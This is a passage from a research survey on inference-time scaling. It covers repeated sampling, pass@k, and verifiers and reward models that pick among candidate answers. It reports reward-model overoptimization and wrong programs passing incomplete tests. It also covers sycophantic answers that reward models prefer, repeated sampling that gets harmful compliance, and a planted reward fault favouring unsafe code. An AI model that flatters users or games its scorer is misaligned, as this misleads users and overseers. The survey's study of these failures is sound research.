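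Some analyses treat separately the problems that the generator has no chance of solving. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call these blind spots and prove that pass@k approaches 100% minus their share as k grows. They note that the share of problems unsolved at any finite k is only an upper limit on the share of blind spots. In their experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the solved share from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more repair. So small a gain is consistent with a ceiling, but also with a group of remaining problems that have success rates around 1 in 1,000, since 16 attempts would solve few of them.

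### Producing a right answer and picking it

Brown and colleagues also tried to select the correct MATH answers without the answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the most that any of these methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Pass@k rose by more than 15 points over the same range, so the methods missed nearly all of the new correct answers that sampling produced.

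Bay and Yearick explain that voting is limited because, with more samples, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. They examined 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy barely changed after 64 samples. More than half the answers were correct on only 20% of the problems, but a correct answer can win with a much smaller share because wrong answers often differ from one another.

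On some problems, taking a vote among more samples makes the answer less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 samples is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

A reward model can select an answer other than the most common one, but it has to pick out a rare correct answer among thousands of wrong ones, and some wrong ones will score highly by mistake, which causes overoptimization. More recent selectors do better than those of 2024. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each repair in SWE-bench Verified. Language models acting as critics rejected some of the attempts, and others compared the remaining ones in pairs. The selectors had no access to the hidden tests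 used to judge the repairs. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks and the selected attempt on 76.4%, while a perfect selector would have reached 79.0%. Of the 118 tasks that the system missed, 105 had no correct repair among the eight attempts, so a better selector could have rescued only 13.

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than judging them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, a set of maths problems, pairwise selection recovered between 77% and 80% of the possible gain with two, four or eight candidates. Critics that scored each answer separately recovered less as the number of candidates grew, because answers tied for the top score more often, on 56% of problems with two candidates and 93% with eight.

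In theory, many votes can make up for a weak judge. If a judge prefers the better of two answers with probability $1/2 + \sigma$, and r votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. In one experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the judge access the software project's files, which raised $\sigma$ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the recovered share of the possible gain from 24% to 40%. By the formula, this reduces the votes needed for 95% reliability from about 940 to about 185. But the measured $\sigma$ is an average over pairs, and more votes don't help on a pair where the judge consistently picks the worse answer. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, one vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and further votes added little.

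Another approach is to combine many different judges. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver from 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree, since two accurate judges will agree more often than two poor ones if their errors are independent. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often answers are right overall.

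With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the averages over four benchmarks were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Ten leading reward models, equally weighted | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% |

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the right option will often appear among 100 answers. The perfect selector's score is therefore weak evidence of what the generator can work out, though Weaver still had to choose the right option. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver has trouble on a harder competition set where few answers are correct. A large number of samples should help most on such problems.

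### Tests that wrong programs pass

A wrong program can pass an incomplete test suite, though programmers often treat test suites as reliable checkers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong programs pass, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks that each have an extended version with many more tests. They selected programs using the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether the selected programs were correct.

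Suppose a generator writes a correct program with probability t and a wrong one that passes the tests with probability f. A system that keeps sampling until something passes will return a correct program with probability

$$\frac{t}{t+f}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of samples, so if t is 1% and f is 0.5%, a third of the accepted programs are wrong however many are sampled.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unselected program from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and improving those tests raises the accuracy that resampling can reach.

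Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to score them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. This limits what their programming results can show. They also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could give different verdicts on the same program, although removing these problems left the results similar. Tests can also reject correct programs. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. These errors do less harm, because more sampling can often produce another correct program that passes.

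Extra samples can even make the results worse, because the problems that need them are the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. On an easy task with t = 50% and f = 1%, 98% of accepted programs are correct. On a hard task with t = 0.1% and f = 1%, only 9% are. With ten samples, the system usually returns nothing for the hard task, which does no harm. With 1,000, it nearly always returns a program, usually a wrong one. When Stroebl and colleagues imposed a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of samples was often below 10, even if samples were free. When that penalty was larger than the reward for a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

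### Open problems and current models

Current frontier models solve nearly all GSM8K and MATH problems at the first attempt, so a test of rare successes now needs much harder problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, with 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing.

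Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which brought the total to five problems and the cost from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the count for each problem, including the benchmark run:

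| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

Repeated sampling contributed little to solving Problems 74 and 126. GPT-6 Astra solved them in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much per token as GPT-6 Astra and could write about twice as much for the same money, so price doesn't explain its failures. One failed attempt is weak evidence about any one model, but eight failures out of eight suggest that the newer model made the difference. The older models got no extra attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how many they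 would have needed.

The other three problems are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's software at first calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices, so failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572 each. The model disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, so a larger budget on the first attempt was enough, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score because it cost more than $300. The proof of problem 571 cost $617, more than any attempt in the benchmark run had been able to spend. Problem 548 is the most likely case of a repeated attempt succeeding by luck, because the benchmark attempt failed after spending at least $545 and another attempt succeeded for $363. The agent's set-up may have differed between those two attempts, though.

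The extra attempts had different budgets and set-ups, so they were not independent samples from one distribution. The number of attempts also varied by problem. For both reasons, the counts don't give a pass@k. Each attempt was also a long search, often lasting many hours, in which the model could submit proofs to Lean, read the errors, consult a library of papers and hand tasks to copies of itself. A successful attempt shows what this whole process can produce, which may be far beyond what the model would write in a single uninterrupted answer.

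The 172 failures are weak evidence about what is impossible. Each of those 56 problems had two to five attempts, and even if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts will all fail about a third of the time. An attempt may also fail after finding the right idea, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least twelve of the 17 had gone unsolved in Epoch AI's attempts with GPT-6 Astra. A list of solutions doesn't show how many attempts were made, so it can't separate the effect of a better generator from that of a bigger search.

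### Capability, values and style

One checked success can settle whether a model has a capability. A proof is correct however many failures came before it, and the failures can be discarded. Values and style, however, depend on how a model usually behaves. One candid answer in 10,000 doesn't make a model honest, yet it would count as a success under pass@k. Because pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any behaviour with a positive probability, an untruncated model would eventually score as having every trait and its opposite.

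Besides maths problems, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. For most of the models, the average success rate followed the same kind of power law as on MATH. Llama 3 8B complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, which shows that a persistent attacker can get a harmful answer from it. An ordinary user's experience depends on how often the model refuses, which pass@k at a large k does not show.

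A selector could still make the whole system behave well by always returning the candid answer, but it would need a way to recognise one. Brown and colleagues note that creative writing needs more subjective comparisons than their pass-or-fail tasks. Judging tact or honesty does too, so the selector has to be a person or a learned reward model.

Even for code, a test suite checks only part of what people want. Stroebl and colleagues asked for particular naming conventions, comments and line lengths, which the tests didn't check. The wrong programs that passed the tests followed these instructions less well than the correct ones. A developer who wants correct code in a given style has to select for both. If one program in 1,000 is correct, and one in ten of those follows the style, finding a program that does both takes, on average, ten times as many samples as finding a correct one.

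## Experiments in which a learned reward model does the selecting

There is no test suite for tact or honesty, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Each training example is a prompt with two answers and a record of which one a person chose. The reward model computes a score $r$ for each answer, and the formula

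$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

turns the difference into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction. This is harmless in best-of-n, which compares answers to a single prompt. A bigger worry is that the reward model may have had few examples to learn from at the extreme top of the score range. People usually compare fairly ordinary answers, but best-of-n with a large n returns answers from that extreme.

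### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring how selection performs as n grows requires knowing the true quality of the selected answers at every n, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. Their generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers that people had written. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model's preferences, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then selected among the generator's answers, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

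The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, Gao and colleagues found that for best-of-n the average gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where unselected answers have a score of zero and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The first sets how fast the score rises to begin with, and the second how strongly it bends downwards. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Since KL divergence is the square of $d$, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For a proxy whose gold score peaks at n = 32, which is 2.5 nats, the formula puts the selected answers back at the level of unselected ones at 10 nats, or n = 60,000.

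They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold score well. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

Larger proxies did better, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as size increased and the gold score reaching a higher peak. More training comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many comparisons a given n requires.

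They also tried a generator with 6 billion parameters. It started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Why the gold score falls

Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because they only slow the rise in quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, even when it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models trained with such a proxy write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

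One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
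| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As soon as there were more candidates, the proxy scored a wrong answer above the right one. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many of them. But the last row also shows a weakness of the whole design, because the gold model scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". Gao and colleagues measured how far a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same family, and they name the remaining gap between the gold model and what people want as their main limitation. The two models may share mistakes, so selection could do more harm than the curves suggest.

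### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence

The same proxies can also train the generator. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning raised the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did, and later lowered it more slowly. But KL divergences from the two methods are not comparable, so this result does not show that training is the gentler method. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that change may have nothing to do with the reward. Best-of-n changes the distribution only according to the scores, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

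When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. The paper warns that this result could depend on its training settings. It also uses the formula to estimate that training a fresh reward model after each of k equal stages would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. This estimate relies on simplifying assumptions, and the paper does not test it.

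### Rising scores and falling accuracy on maths problems

Maths problems allow a check that doesn't rely on a second reward model, because a known answer can settle whether the selected solution was right. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, drew 512 answers to each GSM8K problem from three small generators and let two reward models do the selecting. One was an OASST model with 1.4 billion parameters, from a project published in 2023, and the other a Skywork model with 1.7 billion. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points compared with a single unselected answer, were:

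| Generator | OASST, n = 256 | Skywork, n up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST as the selector, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. A smaller n would have raised Gemma's accuracy by 4.8 points and Llama's by 0.3. Qwen was most accurate at n = 1, where there is no selection, so selecting lowered its accuracy at every larger n tested. Huang and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with an OASST model of this size and older generators.

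Each row of the table holds the generator fixed, so the selector must account for the difference. On Qwen's answers it amounts to 4.6 points, between a small loss and a solid gain. The two reward models are similar in size, which suggests that parameter counts, the variable in Gao and colleagues' experiments, are a poor guide when the training data and the underlying model also differ. (The Skywork results go only as far as n = 256 and can't rule out a fall further on.)

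OASST helped the weakest generator and harmed the strongest. This suggests that a selector that is only slightly informative can still find improvements when most answers are wrong, but its mistakes do more harm when most answers are already right.

### Choosing n without knowing the peak

The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so it can't be used to locate the peak. Choosing n therefore requires measuring true quality, possibly with very little data, perhaps one rated answer per prompt from past users. Schweisthal and colleagues use such records to estimate the average rating under best-of-n for any n. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank $F$ about $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, so they weight each recorded rating by that factor and take the average. Finding the rank requires only some extra samples and their scores, not the generator's probabilities.

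The weights become very uneven at large n. With 3,973 rated answers, the estimate for n = 256 was about as precise as an unweighted average of 25 ratings. The theory predicts about 31, which is 3,973 divided by the coverage coefficient of best-of-256, about 128. To make the estimate more stable, Schweisthal and colleagues combine it with a model's predictions of the ratings, which they correct using the recorded ratings.

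Even so, in the hardest case, Qwen with OASST, where not selecting at all was best, the rule of picking the n with the highest estimate chose a harmful n in 73 of 100 trials. A more cautious rule, which selects only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement, chose a harmful n in 14 trials. But the cautious rule gains less when the selector is good: with Qwen and Skywork, it gained 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the first rule.

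### Sampling from the reweighted distribution

Another response to overoptimization is to stop taking the maximum. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduced, aims at the distribution that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce, in which each output has the generator's probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It gets there by revising one answer many times:

1. The program draws an answer $y$ from the generator and scores it.
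2. It picks a random position in the answer, keeps the text before it, and has the generator write a new ending. This gives a second answer, $y'$.
3. It moves to $y'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stays with $y$. Then it repeats step 2.

$$\min\left\{1,\ e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\;\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The formula comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The program doesn't need the generator's probability for each answer, because the generator wrote the new ending and the chance of proposing it cancels those probabilities. This leaves the difference in reward and a correction for length. The correction is needed because a longer answer has more positions at which the program could cut it.

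A better answer of the same length always replaces the old one. At $\beta$ = 0.5, one that scores half a point lower replaces it 37% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring answers keeps the process from settling on the highest score it can find. More steps bring the samples closer to a fixed distribution, whereas raising n in best-of-n changes the distribution itself. For rewards that follow a bell curve, Faria and Smith estimate that best-of-16 behaves approximately like the reweighted distribution with a $\beta$ of about 0.6 standard deviations of the reward, and best-of-1,024 like one with about 0.3.

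The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and a reward model trained specifically on maths answers as the selector. On GSM8K, best-of-n's error rate initially fell with more samples and was below QAlign's for a while. It began to rise somewhere before the limit of 4,096 samples, while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and a plain majority vote did better than best-of-n. QAlign needed a lot of computation to match the majority vote.

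The second experiment used Tülu 3, a family of open models, with a general-purpose reward model. Here the error rate of best-of-n turned upwards sooner. With 1,024 samples per question, accuracy was:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 74.3% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 85.2% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | 86.3% | 49.4% | 62.3% |
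| QAlign | 87.8% | 58.0% | 67.1% |

The 13.6-point gap between QAlign and best-of-n overstates the effect of QAlign's sampling, because QAlign also takes a vote among all the answers in its chain instead of returning the last one. For open-ended tasks, it returns the answer whose wording overlaps most with the others. A majority vote on ordinary samples, which doesn't use the reward model, scores 8.8 points higher than best-of-n. The remaining 4.8 points are a fairer measure of what the reward model contributes when QAlign uses it. On GSM8K, the corresponding figure is 1.5 points.

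Faria and Smith also compared QAlign with a version of Tülu 3 that its developers had trained directly on 271,000 preference pairs. That model averaged 65.6% with a majority vote over 1,024 answers, slightly less than QAlign achieved by choosing among the outputs of a model without this training. Both methods used the same amount of computation per question, but the comparison didn't count the computation used for training. QAlign has to make its revisions one after another, whereas a program can generate all the answers for a vote at once.

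### How a small preference grows with n

A reward model may also favour traits that its developers never meant to reward, and best-of-n amplifies that preference. Suppose half of a generator's answers flatter the user, scores follow a bell curve, and flattery adds a fifth of a standard deviation. A flattering answer then scores higher than a plain one 56% of the time, a bias that is easy to overlook. Best-of-16 returns a flattering answer about 59% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 66%. If flattery adds a full standard deviation, a flattering answer scores higher than a plain one 76% of the time, best-of-16 returns a flattering answer about 87% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 97%.

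Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a preference of about the smaller size in real data. They use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features and worked out how each feature affected the probability that people preferred an answer. No feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

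### Selecting with a preference model that likes flattery

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, then tested the effect of selecting answers according to such preferences. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. One selector was the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The other was the same reward model with a short exchange placed before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The researchers measured three habits as the number of answers the selector chose from, n, rose from 1 to 32: praising an argument more when the user likes it, adjusting a factual answer to the user's guess, and repeating a user's false claim about who wrote a poem.

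The ordinary selector consistently returned more sycophantic answers than the one primed for truthfulness. Yet compared with unselected answers, it reduced two of the three habits, the adjusted answers and the repeated mistakes. Selection can reduce a habit when the generator's sycophantic answers tend to score below its other answers, even if they still score higher than they should. Repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. A selector's effect on one generator is therefore weak evidence about its effect in training.

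In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had the generator write 4,096 answers that deliberately agreed with the user, and used a reward model to select the most convincing. The Claude 2 reward model scored the selected answer above a bare correction in 95% of cases. It usually scored the selected answer below a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the selected answer higher 45% of the time. People without internet access also preferred the truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more judgements of this kind may not fix the reward model.

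They then tested how well selection could correct for a generator that had been told to flatter. With n = 4,096, the Claude 2 reward model lowered the overall share of sycophantic answers, but by less than the primed version did. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So on roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was among the candidates and the reward model did not choose it.

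### A planted fault

Those experiments can't vary the selector's bias alone. Schweisthal and colleagues did so in a simulation with 24 possible outputs. Sixteen ordinary outputs share 96% of the probability and have a quality between 0.55 and 0.85. Eight rare outputs share the other 4% and have a quality of at most 0.25. The score equals the true quality, except that it is 0.65 too high for the rare outputs.

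With this fault, best-of-8 was the best choice and raised the average quality by 0.07. Best-of-256 lowered it by 0.39, to less than half its original value. The drop occurs because two of the poor outputs, with a combined probability of 1%, now score higher than every ordinary one. At least one of these two appears in about 8% of sets of eight samples, but in 92% of sets of 256.

The same calculation applies to a fault that someone plants on purpose, such as a bonus for answers that recommend a certain product or for unsafe code that contains a certain phrase. Safety depends on whether the generator can plausibly produce, within n samples, a harmful output that scores near the top.

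### Traits that every candidate shares

The ideal selector failed on a quarter of the hardest misconceptions because none of the 4,096 candidate answers was truthful. (Claude 2 judged truthfulness, so a few answers may have been misclassified.) The generator's chance of answering such a prompt truthfully was probably below 1 in 1,000. This case is extreme because the prompt had told the generator to flatter, but the limit applies generally. If only 1 in 10,000 of a generator's answers to a prompt lacks some trait, then 97% of the time all 256 candidates will have that trait, and so will the selected answer.

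*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. It concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and in the imitation of example answers, with training on preferences playing a secondary role. If that is right, even a flawless reward model would be choosing among answers from a generator that tends to flatter, and its effect would depend on how often the generator writes a frank answer.

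For qualities that come in degrees, similarity among a model's answers reduces the gain from selection but doesn't eliminate it. Best-of-n raises the average score in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt. If one generator's answers vary half as much in quality as another's, choosing the best of 1,000 answers from the first improves on its average only as much as choosing the best of 12 does for the second.

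*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models are strikingly uniform in open-ended writing. In its best-known example, it reports that when many models were asked for a metaphor involving time, their replies fell into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this example using several methods of grouping the replies, including labels for what each one compares time to. The results of every method contradicted the two-cluster finding.

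Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original work compared the similarity of replies to one prompt with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts. Replies to a request about time will resemble each other more than they resemble replies about cooking, even if different people write them. When they used a stricter baseline, much of the apparent uniformity disappeared, though some remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

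Predicting the result of best-of-n requires counting how many candidates have the wanted trait, which an overall similarity score doesn't measure. A hundred replies may use a hundred different images for time and all be sentimental, so no selector could find a dry one. Or they may be nearly identical in wording but differ in the one digit that makes an answer correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes replies more varied, contrary to the earlier paper's view that the lack of variety has to be fixed in training. In best-of-n, changing the prompt can help more than increasing n. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies to the usual prompt lacks some trait, but 1 in 5 does when the prompt asks for something different. A thousand samples from the usual prompt would include such a reply about 10% of the time, while ten samples from the other prompt would include one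 89% of the time. This improvement comes from changing the generator's distribution, which someone who controls only the scores can't do.

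## Comparisons of reward-trained models with the models they started from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by repeatedly selecting among its own outputs. A program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, draws a group of attempts, marks each one right or wrong, and adjusts the model to make the right ones more likely. The model is never shown a solution, so it learns only from this selection. If the trained model can do things its starting model could not, then selection can take a model further when the model learns from it than when it doesn't.

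A widely used algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and training raises the probability of attempts with positive weights and lowers that of the others. If one attempt in 16 is right, its weight is 3.9 and each wrong attempt's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a success to learn from.

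In a simpler method, a program keeps the correct attempts and the model learns to imitate them. With unlimited data and perfect imitation, the trained model would produce only the generator's correct answers, in the same relative proportions as before. GRPO also makes wrong attempts less likely, and it draws fresh attempts from the updated model at every step. In the ideal case, neither method can produce an output that the generator had no chance of producing, but a real network may learn something that carries over to problems it never solved, or lose solutions it used to find.

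### Why the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare trained models with their starting models. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model misses even after many attempts. For maths, they started with Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

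With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the starting models. As the number of attempts (k) grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in maths problems with pictures.

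A crossing can occur when training makes a model much more reliable on most problems but nearly unable to solve the rest. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves 80 of them 90% of the time and the other 20 once in 10,000 attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72 on average and the starting model solves 10. With 16 attempts, the starting model is slightly ahead. With 100, it solves nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves about 80.

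Ideal reweighting can't cause a crossing. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then can't fall at any k. A crossing therefore means that real training has made correct answers to some problems rarer, which the support theorem doesn't predict.

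The sampling settings can exaggerate such losses. Both research teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, this temperature changes them to 91% and 9%, and top-p keeps both. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the temperature changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p removes the second token, so it is never sampled (assuming the software applies the temperature first, as is common). Yue and colleagues tried raising the trained models' temperature until their outputs were as varied as the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k, so the settings explain only part of the loss.

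One of their experiments followed a 7-billion-parameter model as GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others held back for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

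Nearly all the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which the score at k = 256 fell by less than one point. After that, the model mostly improved on the problems it was training on, and the losses at large k grew. In the last row, the trained model solved 28.3% of the new problems at the first attempt, while a perfect checker choosing among 256 attempts by the untrained model would have found correct answers to 69.1%.

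Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and its starting model solved those 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model could also solve 19 of them.

Their other evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the starting model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as its own more typical ones. This is weaker support, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because a solution with ordinary perplexity can still contain a step that the starting model almost never takes. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the starting model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that step raises the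 perplexity by only about 1%.

### Questions gained and questions lost

A pass@k score can stay the same while the solved questions change. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the two models question by question, using their measure of empirical support (at least one success within a fixed number of samples). In the revised text of *The Invisible Leash*, they sort questions into four categories. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had an unusually long course of RLVR, the counts were:

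| Category | Starting model succeeds | Trained model succeeds | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation (P) | Yes | Yes | 2,388 |
| Expansion (E) | No | Yes | 48 |
| Shrinkage (S) | Yes | No | 175 |
| Out of support (O) | No | No | 793 |

Four measures summarise the counts. The support retention rate, $P/(P+S)$, is the share of the starting model's successes that the trained model retains, here 93%. The new discovery rate, $E/(P+E)$, is the share of the trained model's successes that are new, 2%. Their harmonic mean, the support dynamic score, is high only if both are high, and is 0.04. The net support change rate, $(E-S)/(P+E+S)$, is −5%, and was negative for all eight trained models in the comparison.

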